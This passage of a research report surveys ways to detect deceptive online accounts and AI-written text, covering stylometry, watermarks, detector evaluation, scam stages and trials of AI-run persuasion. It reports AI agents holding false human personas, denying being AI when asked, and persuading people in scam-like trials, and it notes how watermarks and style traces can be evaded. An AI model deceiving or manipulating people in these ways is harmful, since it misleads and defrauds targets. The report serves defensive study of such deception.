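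Any two accounts that have each commented on only one proposal, and the same one, have a cosine similarity of exactly 1, so the measure can't distinguish accounts that work together from those of unrelated, honest people. Pacheco and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding accounts with little activity, requiring at least five tweets with images in one case study and ten retweets in another. Kumar and colleagues studied pairs of sockpuppets, but those accounts had written an average of 699 posts each.

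## Comparing writing style and spotting machine-written text

When two accounts have each posted only a few comments, investigators have no history of coordination to study, but they can examine the text. They might use it to link the accounts to one author, to recognise a known troll farm's themes and phrasing, or to decide whether a machine wrote it. Linking accounts requires a fair amount of writing from both, recognising a troll farm requires examples of its earlier posts, and spotting machine-written text requires knowledge of how people and language models write differently.

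### Linking two accounts to one author

*Stylometry* means inferring who wrote a text from measurable habits of style. In *A Case Study of Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia*, Solorio, Hasan and Mizan (2013) applied it to editors accused of running several accounts, for example to get round a ban or fake majority support. They used comments from talk pages, where editors discuss articles, because the articles have a uniform style.

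The researchers first removed any text that the account holder had not written. A program then converted each comment into 239 numbers, 150 of which recorded how often the editor used particular function words, such as "the", "my" and "since", which people use whatever the subject. The others covered punctuation, parts of speech, letter frequencies and recurring mistakes. For instance, an editor called Inanna habitually left no space after a full stop, and so did Altau, which Wikipedia confirmed as Inanna's sockpuppet.

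Many stylometric systems also count character sequences, which capture spelling, punctuation and word endings together. The five-character sequences in "it's fine" include "it's " and "'s fi". A simple similarity measure divides the number of different sequences that two texts share by the number in the text with fewer. If one text contains 400 different sequences, the other contains 500 and they share 100, the similarity is 100/400, or 0.25.

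That figure means little by itself, because people who discuss the same article will share its vocabulary. *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025) notes that researchers have long known that topic can cause errors in these comparisons. Analysts can reduce the problem by replacing nouns, verbs and other topic words with grammatical labels. They can also compare the disputed text with other people's writing on similar subjects. A match counts for more if the suspect's writing is closer to the disputed text than nearly everyone else's. The best match may still be wrong, because the true author could be someone the analyst never considered. *Detecting Sockpuppets in Deceptive Opinion Spam* (2017) adds that a sockpuppet's operator may use each account only a few times, which leaves little text to compare.

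For each Wikipedia case, Solorio and colleagues trained a classifier on comments by the suspected main account and by uninvolved editors. It classified each comment from the second account separately, and the majority result decided the case. On average, there were about 80 comments per editor for training and eight for testing. The classifier decided 68.8 per cent of 77 cases correctly, while calling every suspect a sockpuppet would have been right in 53.2 per cent. Removing function words reduced performance the most. In one apparent error, the classifier attributed the two accounts to different people. That result may have been correct, because Wikipedia's investigators had suspected that a second real person was acting under the first one's influence. The team's larger test, in *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia* (2013), covered 623 cases and reached an F1 score of 73 per cent.

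Even with more data, matching accounts by writing style still produces many errors. For *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, Raszewski and De Kock (2025) collected 23,610 investigations. They trained a model on thousands of earlier cases so that it could adapt quickly to a new author. Given one accused account's edits, the model looks for the same author's edits among those of other accounts. On 1,355 test cases, it reached a precision of 69 per cent and a recall of 71 per cent. Without the earlier cases, the same model had a precision of 60 per cent. Sockpuppets had made about a third of the edits in the data. Their share is far smaller on Wikipedia as a whole, so more of the model's flags would be wrong there.

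For each edit, the system received only the name of the edited article and the editor's short note, and about a quarter of the edits had no note. Raszewski and De Kock conclude that the system cannot replace human investigators. They also recommend testing it against sockpuppets that use language models to write their edits or disguise their style.

Stylometry has done better against AI imitations of a named person. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, imitate real people's emails, text messages and tweets. Six methods for judging whether a particular person wrote a text mostly rejected the imitations, most confidently for tweets and least confidently for emails. Some methods rejected the imitations more reliably than genuine writing by somebody else, perhaps partly because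 GPT-4o's vocabulary was more varied than a real person's usually is. Newer models may imitate people better.

This kind of check also requires genuine writing by the person named on the account. An investigator could compare a suspicious message with the real Susie Wiles's emails, but couldn't do the same for Lena Brandt, who never wrote any.

### The language of Russian trolls

Investigators can also look for habits that a whole organisation shares. In *Linguistic Cues to Deception*, Addawood, Badawy and colleagues (2019) compared 1,148 Russian troll accounts active on Twitter in 2016 with more than a million other users. They drew 49 possible cues from theories of how people lie, which suggest that liars avoid the word "I", hedge more and give fewer details that could expose them.

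As predicted, the trolls referred to themselves less than other users did and used fewer words such as "because". Contrary to the predictions, they also hedged less and wrote with less emotion. A classifier that combined the cues with account data reached an average F1 score of 82 per cent and a recall of 88 per cent. Its strongest predictors included the numbers of hashtags, retweets and tweets, which probably reflect the trolls' need for an audience more than any mental strain of lying.

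Other differences in language are real but too small to identify an account. *Troll and divide* found that Russian trolls used more polarised language than a sample of American users, but the average difference was only 0.17 standard deviations, so the two groups overlapped almost completely.

*TexTrolls* (2019) looked for signs that the trolls' native language was not English, such as unusual grammar. Posts written by a language model would probably contain fewer of these signs. Themes are no more dependable, because they change with the task. For example, miraholt31 was arguing about a code change and had no reason to mention American politics.

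### How machine-text detectors work

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word and usually choosing a likely one. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which may be parts of words.) A detector can run a model over a finished text and check how probable each word was. The usual summary is *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ],

where n is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to word i. A low value means that the text was predictable, which makes it more likely that a machine wrote it.

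A single unusual word can change whether a short post is judged machine-written. Suppose a post has four words, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4. Its perplexity is 2.2, but it would be 5.9 if the third word had a probability of 0.01. In a 100-word text with otherwise the same pattern, one such word would raise the perplexity only from 2.2 to 2.3.

People also write predictable sentences, so newer methods of this kind make further comparisons. Binoculars uses two related models to estimate how predictable a text should be in its context. Fast-DetectGPT compares the words in the text with others that a model might have chosen. GECScore has a model correct the text's grammar and measures how much the text changes, on the assumption that people make more mistakes than machines.

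A *trained classifier* instead learns from examples labelled as human- or machine-written. It can pick up much subtler differences, but it may also learn patterns specific to the models and subjects in its training data.

A *watermark* is a hidden pattern that a model's developer adds as the model writes. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a well-known design in 2023. Before each new word, the software uses a key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, then makes the green words slightly more likely. Anyone with the key can later count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green each time, ordinary text should contain about as many green words as red ones. The strength of the evidence is

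z = (g − n/2) / (√n / 2),

where g is the number of green words among n words. If 130 words in a 200-word text are green, z is 4.2, and chance would produce a result like that less than once in 10,000 texts. If 13 words in a 20-word post are green, the proportion is the same, but z is only 1.3. Chance would produce at least that many green words about 13 per cent of the time.

The absence of a watermark is weak evidence that a person wrote the text. An operator can use an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download and run on private machines, and nobody can force the operator to keep the watermark on.

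### Training a detector on imitations of real users

Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) suspected that classifiers do badly on social media because their training examples are unrealistic, such as posts that a model has only rephrased. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, they built a dataset in which a model poses as a particular user.

The dataset paired real messages from 20 Reddit forums and 16 Telegram chats, in 17 languages, with AI imitations. For each user, a language model described the person's interests and opinions using only their older discussions. Another model then received one of the user's more recent discussions and wrote what that user might have posted, at the same point in the conversation and at about the same length. Because both messages in a pair represented the same person in the same conversation, a detector could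 not tell them apart by subject alone. Two open-weight models wrote the imitations, a small one from Google's Gemma family and a much larger one from Alibaba's Qwen family. The dataset had 263,594 pairs, based on 73,521 real messages from 6,326 users.

Trokhymovych and colleagues tested detectors on users whose messages had not appeared in training and on fox8, the real Twitter botnet from 2023, which none of the detectors had trained on. The table shows how often each kind of detector ranked an AI message or account above a human one. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

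| Detector | Single messages, new dataset | Single messages, fox8 | Whole accounts, fox8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and GECScore | 65–68% | 54–59% | 67–81% |
| Two classifiers trained on earlier datasets | 60–70% | 58–62% | 74–86% |
| Classifier using hand-picked linguistic features, trained on the new data | 86% | 60% | 91% |
| Three language models trained on the new data | 96–97% | 71–72% | 94–99% |

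Training on the imitations helped a great deal, but the scores of 96 and 97 per cent probably overstate how well the detectors would do on new fakes. The same two models wrote both the training and the test imitations, so the detectors could learn patterns specific to those models' writing. The detectors' much lower scores on single messages from fox8 fit this explanation. One of the older classifiers shows the same problem more clearly, scoring 99.9 per cent on the kind of data it had trained on and 62 per cent on fox8.

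Whole accounts were easier to judge because the researchers could average the scores of many messages. With 20 messages per account, one of their detectors reached about 97 per cent on fox8. Longer messages were also easier to judge. On the new dataset, the best detector scored 92 per cent for messages of up to 50 characters and 99 per cent for those over 150. The older detectors scored only 58 to 63 per cent on the shortest messages.

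The best detector scored between 93 and 98 per cent in 16 of the languages but only 73 per cent in Chinese. It scored 96 per cent on text from the larger model and 98 per cent on text from the smaller one. It also did worse on the more closely tailored imitations (95 per cent) than on the others (99 per cent). Trokhymovych and colleagues conclude that developers need to keep retraining detectors as language models improve.

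The researchers also warn that fox8 is a fairly easy test, because its bots revealed themselves in their posts. Some supposedly human Telegram messages may have come from software, although the Reddit messages, which date from 2018 or earlier, are a safer baseline. They say that nobody should use their detectors to ban accounts automatically.

### One model behind many personas

An operator can give each account a different name, job and set of opinions, but a single model may write for all of them. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, tested whether the model's style still shows. They simulated a social network in which five open-weight models took turns playing 43 personas based on Moltbook accounts, producing 145,090 posts and comments.

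A classifier that counted words and character sequences identified the model behind a single post or comment 92 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy was 90 per cent for personas that were not in its training data. It identified the persona only 33 per cent of the time, though guessing would have been right about 2 per cent of the time. When the researchers combined everything a model had written as one persona, the closest match was usually the same model's writing as a different persona. For example, one model used "resonates deeply" unusually often across its personas.

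*LLMpedia* (2026) also found that the use of function words hardly changed across personas, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to 0.98. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all English texts use words such as "the" and "of" heavily.

Heavy editing weakens these traces without removing them. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of eight models, each from a different family, wrote a text. It was right 81 per cent of the time on unaltered responses and 56 per cent after the researchers had altered them heavily, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Related models were much harder to tell apart. For pairs of Meta's Llama models, accuracy ranged from 61 to 72 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Most of the texts were over 50 words, so these figures may not apply to short replies.

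The persona may affect how strongly a model's own style shows. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) argues that a persona defined mainly by its interests leaves the model writing in its default style. In *Back in Style* (2026), a pilot study of simulated customers, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues made personas more stylistically distinct for most of the models they tested. The high accuracy in Roytburg and Ippolito's simulation may therefore not hold for an operator who designs each persona more carefully.

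A model can also pick up another model's style. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) reports that when one model took over a conversation from another, its replies moved towards the earlier model's style, and the effect remained six turns later. If several agents share an account, as happened on GitHub in July, a message's style may therefore point to the wrong model.

Even a correct match in writing style doesn't show that the same operator runs both accounts. Suppose 1,000 accounts on a platform use the same popular model to write their posts. They form 499,500 pairs, and every pair may share the model's style. If one operator runs five of these accounts and the rest are run separately, only ten pairs share an operator. The model's style might have matched miraholt31 with Lena Brandt, but it could also match any two honest developers who had Claude draft their comments.

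A match is more informative if the model is rare on the platform, or if the accounts share phrases that other users of the model don't. The 33 per cent result for personas suggests that an operator's instructions can also leave traces. But it comes from a simulation in which the classifier already had labelled examples of every persona, which an investigator looking at unknown accounts wouldn't have.

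### Honest people who write with AI

People who post under their own names also draft with AI, so a moderator can misjudge an account even when a detector correctly flags its text as machine-written. Trokhymovych and colleagues cite research that found a substantial rise in AI-written text on social media since 2022, so this problem is likely to grow.

Detectors have also flagged writing by people who did not use AI. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, a 2023 paper by Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University, tested seven detectors on essays that included 91 written for the TOEFL, an exam for people whose first language isn't English. On average, the detectors labelled 61 per cent of the TOEFL essays as machine-written, but they made few such mistakes with essays by American eighth-graders. The likely reason is that people with a smaller vocabulary tend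 to choose common words, which makes their writing more predictable.

Later work suggests that this bias is avoidable, at least for essays. In 2024, Yang Jiang and colleagues at the Educational Testing Service, which runs the GRE, built detectors using a large sample of essays from that exam. The detectors were almost perfectly accurate and showed no bias against non-native speakers. However, the researchers designed them only for the GRE, whose essays are much longer than most online comments.

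Those results don't show that newer detectors are fair to non-native writers on social media. Trokhymovych and colleagues compared languages but did not separate native from non-native writers within a language. A detector that does well on Russian and English posts might still wrongly flag a Russian speaker who writes in English.

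## Catching deception in direct approaches

Social engineering can succeed by persuading one person once, so it gives defenders less to compare than a troll farm's posts, which have to reach thousands of people to shift public opinion. The whole approach may consist of three emails in a private inbox, or a chat in an encrypted app that the platform cannot read. Noticing the deception is therefore largely up to the target.

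### From research to follow-up

Gangs that run relationship scams divide the work into stages. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from compounds in South-East Asia, including 115 low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors. The compounds specialise in "romance-baiting", in which an invented friend or lover persuades the target to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment.

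The workers make first contact through dating profiles or texts supposedly sent to a wrong number. They do much of their research in the first few conversations, asking about the target's job, family and investments, and drop anyone who seems poor or sceptical. Over the following weeks they build trust with daily messages, usually after persuading the target to move to an encrypted app. Senior staff then take over and make the request, letting the target withdraw small "profits" before pressing for larger sums. The follow-up begins when the target tries to get the money out and faces invented fees and frozen accounts.

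The agent in AISI's test went through the same stages but with different emphasis. It researched thoroughly, spent little time building trust, and put most of its follow-up into arguing with Demir. The table lists what each party might notice in either kind of approach.

| Stage | The target | The platform | The target's employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Usually nothing | One account viewing the profiles of many colleagues | Strangers asking who handles payments or releases |
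| First contact | A stranger who knows a lot about them, or a "wrong number" who keeps chatting | A new account writing to many people, few of whom reply | One sender or web domain writing to several staff |
| Building trust | Fast intimacy, and pressure to move to another app | The invitation to move, followed by silence | Work discussions moving to private accounts |
| Request | Urgency, secrecy or an unusual procedure | A link, file or payment address that other users have reported | A payment, login or code change outside the normal process |
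| Follow-up | Pressure after a refusal, or a newcomer who vouches for the first contact | New accounts joining the same conversation | Unexpected activity after somebody has approved the request |

Most of the signs in the last two columns depend on repetition, so an approach to a single person produces few of them. Once the chat moves to an encrypted app, the original platform may see nothing more until someone complains.

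### Trials of AI-run deception

Spear phishing, a fraudulent message tailored to its recipient, covers the first two stages and a small request. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), researchers sent four kinds of email to 101 people and counted how many clicked a link. The click rate was 12 per cent for ordinary phishing emails (the control group), 54 per cent for emails by human experts, 54 per cent for emails that an AI system researched and wrote alone, and 56 per cent when a person helped the AI.

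The groups were too small to show whether AI was slightly better or worse than the experts, but both clearly outperformed the generic emails. The AI system also did the research and writing faster than people. About 40 per cent of the recipients in both AI groups mentioned personalisation as a reason for trusting the email, compared with about 20 per cent in the expert group. Clicking a link is a smaller step than typing a password, so the click rates don't show how many people would have revealed any information.

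Gressel and colleagues tested how well an AI agent and people could build trust over a week. They told 22 volunteers that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person with six hours' training in the scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent built on now-superseded models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46 per cent of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18 per cent (about four). Volunteers also gave the agent higher scores for trust and sent it at least 70 per cent of their messages.

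The comparison has several weaknesses. The agent recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle game, so some volunteers may have preferred one app. The human partners were university staff doing the study as part of their job, whereas real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss a quota. The volunteers had to keep talking, so the trial doesn't show how many people would have ignored the agent's first message. Installing a free app also risks much less than handing over savings. Even so, an agent kept up a false identity for a week and got people to do what it asked.

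The gangs had not automated the whole process when the interviews ended in 2025. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 said their groups used ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish and draft replies. Forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model to run every conversation. Gressel and colleagues expect that to change, because 87 per cent of the workers in the operation they mapped handled first contact and trust-building, which consist almost entirely of text.

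### Can people tell?

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) used this three-way format, in which a judge who guessed would be right half the time. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges in those tests picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of games when it was told to play a persona. It also describes an earlier game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. Players who talked to a bot recognised it 60 per cent of the time.

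More time may help people detect an AI. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the model for the human. However, the study used the older GPT-4, so a weaker model may partly explain the result.

The volunteers in the WhatsApp trial had a week to notice the agent, but nobody had told them to look for a machine. Some briefly suspected it, but nearly all of them dismissed the suspicion. One asked whether it was using AI to answer and believed its denial. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers identified the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It also suggests that the conversations contained clues the volunteers could use once they knew that exactly one partner was a machine. A real target doesn't have that knowledge or a second partner for comparison.

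Asking an account whether it is run by an AI is not a reliable test. Gressel and colleagues asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five direct questions, such as "Are you a bot?" The models had instructions to maintain a human persona, and none identified itself as an AI in 300 sessions.

Improvised tests have become less reliable too. Malwarebytes' *Flirty OnlyFans promoters on X may be using AI to appear human* (2026) describes accounts that followed the same script until the developer Álvaro Martínez Majado tested them. One obeyed an instruction he had written in code, and others sent voice notes containing words he had chosen. The replies suggest, but don't prove, that the accounts combined scripts with a language model. A target could easily have been wrong to take a personalised voice note as proof of a real person.

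Impersonating a named person should be harder, since friends know how that person talks. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system from ten years of one researcher's messages and tested it on 20 friends and colleagues. They correctly chose the researcher over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. They chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds where a human friend competed with it to imitate the researcher. Neither result differs reliably from chance. The rules also banned questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", which a suspicious friend would naturally ask.

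### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. They ran 34 accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A user who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta".

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary, explains that language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, another model chose one, and a researcher reviewed it. For some posts, the models also received the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, inferred from earlier posts. These personalised replies earned a delta 18 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for replies based only on the post and about 3 per cent for ordinary users' replies. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts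 but analysed only 478, because they excluded posts that users later deleted.

The accounts claimed invented identities to strengthen their arguments. AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces the forum moderators' announcement, which lists a supposed rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, later analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43 per cent claimed some personal identity or experience.

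The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on AI comments. Their university's ethics committee warned them beforehand that the study was "exceptionally challenging", according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The committee advised them to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The moderators say the researchers then switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

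In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst said that consent matters even when the risk is low, because people who take part in a study are providing a service. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, who argued that the experiment had harmed the forum by giving members reason to doubt that they were debating with people. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without deceiving anyone. The university initially called the risks minimal and gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers apologised and dropped their plan to publish.

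They state in their summary that users "never raised concerns" that AI had written the comments, and take this as a hint that AI botnets could blend into online communities. The users' silence is weak evidence that nobody suspected anything. The moderators had to reassure users in their announcement that discussing the fake accounts would not break one of the forum's rules, so some users may have kept earlier suspicions to themselves.

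Reddit did better than the users. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* reports that Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts, and a spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of them before the researchers came forward. If so, its recall was about 62 per cent. Reddit hasn't explained how it identified the accounts, and it may have noticed how they registered or connected rather than what they wrote. It also hasn't published how many honest accounts the same checks removed.

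Jaidka and Ahmed found that the AI comments appealed to authority more often than human ones and were more adversarial. They didn't test whether an account could be identified from those differences. The experiment provides little evidence about autonomous agents or private approaches, since a person checked every comment and all of them were public.

### Honeypots

A honeypot is a decoy that attracts attackers so defenders can study them. *TBTrackerX*, presented by Akhtar, Masood and colleagues at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, describes a honeypot for accounts on X that reply automatically to certain words. One decoy account posted short pleas such as "I need help with my metamask account" (MetaMask is a cryptocurrency wallet) twice a day throughout March 2024, and never answered the replies. Each post contained one of ten keywords. Seven of these attracted fake support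 staff, sellers of illegal products or people promising gifts, and the other three mostly attracted freelancers offering to design logos or write essays.

It received 4,452 replies from 2,647 accounts. About half of the malicious accounts had been created in the previous two months. Their replies usually meant the same thing but shared few words, which would defeat a filter that looks for identical text. The contact details were harder to vary, because every fake helper had to send victims to someone who could take their money. In the fake-support campaigns, at least ten accounts promoted each of 20 contact points, such as email addresses.

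X had suspended between 57 and 67 per cent of the accounts in each malicious group by December 2024, but 640 remained active. Akhtar and colleagues then trained a classifier on the accounts' profiles and replies, which reached an F1 score of 88 per cent. It was less dependable with unfamiliar scams. When they trained it on two kinds of malicious campaign and tested it on the third, recall ranged from 57 to 94 per cent. Adding a fifth of the accounts of the third kind to the training data raised recall to at least 89 per cent.

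What a honeypot catches depends on its bait, and the researchers chose keywords that already attracted bots, so their data cannot show what share of X's accounts are scams. They used one account, posted mainly in English, and missed some accounts that disappeared between their twice-daily collections. Their labels also relied partly on X's suspensions, which favours scams that X can already detect. Above all, the method catches accounts that reply to anyone who uses the right keyword, and an agent targeting one software maintainer would have no reason to do that.

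An employer could put bait where such an agent does its research, such as a decoy address on a staff page. Salespeople and job applicants would write to that address too, so a message to it would justify a closer look at the sender but not an accusation.

### Defences that don't depend on recognising AI

A target can refuse a fraudulent request without knowing who or what sent it. They can check the request through a second channel, using contact details they already had or found independently. Malwarebytes' *Scammers target OnlyFans users with deepfakes* (2026) advises fans who hear from a supposed creator on another platform to check with the creator through a verified account. Similarly, a minister who received a surprising message in Susie Wiles's name could ring her office.

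Checking a sender's identity is unsafe if the sender chooses the channel. The fake support staff on X gave out email addresses that reached the scammers. Video calls are unsafe for the same reason. Gressel and colleagues found that gangs routinely used face-swapping software in brief calls meant to prove a persona was real.

A target who suspects that the sender may be fabricated can check with whoever the sender claims to represent. Journalists who heard from June Barton could have asked the founder of the app she was promoting. But Lena Brandt claimed only to be a user of myNetwork, so nobody could have confirmed or denied her story.

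In such cases the target can judge the request on its merits, as myNetwork's maintainer did when he refused the code for security reasons. Malwarebytes gives similar advice about the flirtatious accounts on X: "Judge the account by what it wants you to do". A payment request has no code to inspect, but the target can instead ask whether the payment would make sense even if the sender were genuine, since a real friend may also recommend a bad investment.

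Organisations can require approval from people they already know. If a project counts only reviews by established contributors, an attacker can't use a second, new fake account to approve the first one's changes. A company can require two named employees to approve any change to a supplier's bank details. The rule is weaker against a patient attacker like Jia Tan, who first became an established contributor to XZ Utils. It also slows down honest newcomers. Formal identity checks might help these newcomers, but a verified person can still submit malicious code.

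Combining reports from different targets can supply some of the evidence that a single approach lacks. Suppose an agent writes to one employee at each of 40 companies and one in ten reports it. Four security teams each receive a single odd email and have no reason to suspect a campaign. If they send the details to a shared reporting service, it can search for a common link, file, payment account or reply address. The X study suggests this could work, since the fake helpers kept directing people to the same contacts. An agent that opens new accounts for every target would leave less to match. The service would also have to verify reports before acting, or scammers could use false complaints to get honest people banned.

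### Scanning messages

A platform could look for deception by scanning private messages, but with end-to-end encryption only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them. To scan them, the platform would have to weaken the encryption or inspect messages on users' devices. Either would expose the conversations of all users, including journalists' sources and people seeking medical advice.

Giving up that privacy might do very little to catch relationship scams. Gressel and colleagues tested three commercial filters on 250 invented romance-baiting conversations, which covered first contact and trust-building but not the request for money. The filters flagged between 2 and 19 per cent of the conversations, and every flag was for something harmless, such as an affectionate joke that one filter labelled as harassment. The best filter caught 98 per cent of invented tax scams, which were full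 of threats and urgent demands.

That filter also flagged one of 250 ordinary chats. The sample is too small to give a reliable error rate, but if the rate were 0.4 per cent, a service with ten million honest conversations a week would flag 40,000 of them. Gressel and colleagues recommend examining how a whole conversation develops, for example whether sudden intimacy leads to talk of investments. This might catch more scams, but it would require analysing weeks of private messages instead of a single message.

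The recipient can avoid much of this conflict by sharing a suspicious conversation or running a checker that keeps the messages on their own device. Platforms can also limit how many strangers a new account may contact without reading what it writes. These measures leave encryption intact, but the first two work only if the recipient becomes suspicious or decides to use a checker, and the limit won't stop an agent that contacts only one person.

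## Testing a detector and deciding when to act

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts and AI agents run 1 per cent of them. For simplicity, assume that all the agent-run accounts are deceptive and all the others are honest. A detector with 90 per cent recall and a 2 per cent false positive rate flags 9,000 of the 10,000 agent-run accounts. It also wrongly flags 19,800 of the 990,000 honest ones. Its precision is 9,000 / 28,800, or 31 per cent, so more than two-thirds of its flags are wrong.

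The general formula is

precision = rb / [rb + f(1 − b)],

where r is recall, b is the base rate and f is the false positive rate. The table shows what happens when one of the three changes.

| Base rate | Recall | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 2% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2% | 900 | 19,980 | 4% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 5,000 | 19,800 | 20% |
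| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

The third row could describe the same detector a year later, after operators have switched to models it detects less well. The platform would see slightly fewer flags and might not notice that the detector was now missing half the agents. The last row shows how few honest accounts a detector can flag before its results become unreliable.

### Why published scores mislead

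Researchers often test detectors on roughly equal numbers of fake and honest accounts. With 1,000 of each, the detector in the first row would flag 900 fakes and 20 honest accounts. Its precision would be 98 per cent and its accuracy 94 per cent, although the detector is the same.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, measured this effect on Botometer. They collected daily scores for 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019. Many were easy cases, such as members of parliament and bots that identified themselves as bots. The researchers then resampled the data so that bots made up 15 per cent of accounts, an earlier estimate for Twitter as a whole. At a cutoff from a previous study, precision was 59 per cent and recall about 20 per cent. For German politicians mixed with bots that mostly posted in English, precision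 was 24 per cent and recall about 10 per cent.

Another common measure is how often a detector ranks a random bot above a random person. This doesn't depend on the share of accounts that are bots, so it stayed at 85 per cent when Rauchfleisch and Kaiser changed that share. A platform therefore can't work out from this figure alone how many of its flags would be wrong. The detector's verdict also changed over the three months for 27 per cent of the self-declared bots, which scored above the cutoff on some days and below it on others.

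Test data can also contain clues that don't exist elsewhere. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) re-examined 11 standard collections of labelled Twitter accounts. They replaced complex detectors with simple rules based on at most four yes-or-no questions about an account. Ten of the collections had a published best accuracy, and the simple rules were within five percentage points of it on seven of them.

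In one widely used collection of labelled accounts, checking whether an account had used the word "earthquake" was enough to classify it with 98 per cent accuracy. The human accounts in that collection came from an earlier project on natural disasters. In another collection, checking whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82 per cent accuracy, partly because its creators had automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

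Hays and colleagues then trained detectors on all the collections but one and tested them on the one left out. They scored each detector by averaging the share of bots and the share of people it classified correctly, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The detectors scored between 52 and 57 per cent on six of the ten collections. The three highest scores, from 77 to 84 per cent, were on collections that shared accounts or methods with the training data. These detectors used only basic counts, such as followers and tweets, but in a related test, adding the other features that pairs of collections had in common made little difference.

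### The dispute over Botometer

*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, by Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil, repeated a study that had concluded that 9.9 per cent of German parties' Twitter followers were bots during the 2017 election campaign. In May 2019, the same Botometer cutoff flagged 51.8 per cent of followers. Gallwitz and Kreil inspected 109 of the 270,572 flagged accounts by hand and found no bots. More than a fifth of the 109 had tweeted only once.

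They also obtained the list of flagged accounts from a study of tweets about vaccines. Of the 121 they could inspect, 116 showed no sign of automation, and many belonged to doctors or researchers posting under their own names. The other five were harmless, including a feed of job adverts.

Gallwitz and Kreil also argue that counting the accounts that score above a cutoff is a circular way to estimate how many bots exist, because the best cutoff depends on how common bots are. A researcher who expects many bots will choose a low cutoff and find many.

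Two of Botometer's developers, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, helped write a reply to both sets of critics, *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023). They argue that a test should use the same definition of a bot as the detector. Many detectors count any partly automated account as a bot, whereas Gallwitz and Kreil were looking for malicious accounts that pretended to be human, and they labelled automated news feeds as human. Cresci, Yang and colleagues also accuse Gallwitz and Kreil of ignoring suspended accounts or counting those accounts as human. They call Hays and colleagues' comparison unfair because it pitted rules made for one collection against general-purpose tools. They add that both groups of critics tested only detectors that learn from labelled accounts and ignored those that look for coordinated groups.

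Disagreement over definitions doesn't explain the vaccine results, since the 116 accounts showed no automation at all. Missing accounts don't explain them either, because only 11 of the 132 accounts in the original sample had disappeared. Even if all 11 were bots, 88 per cent of the flags would be wrong. But these checks covered only two uses of one tool, which is too little to support Gallwitz and Kreil's claim that the whole field is "fundamentally flawed". Gallwitz and Kreil might also have mistaken a well-disguised bot for a person. Cresci and colleagues themselves call bot detection "nowhere near to being a solved problem" and, like Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, recommend checking a sample of any detector's results by hand.

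### Confirmed cases are the ones already caught

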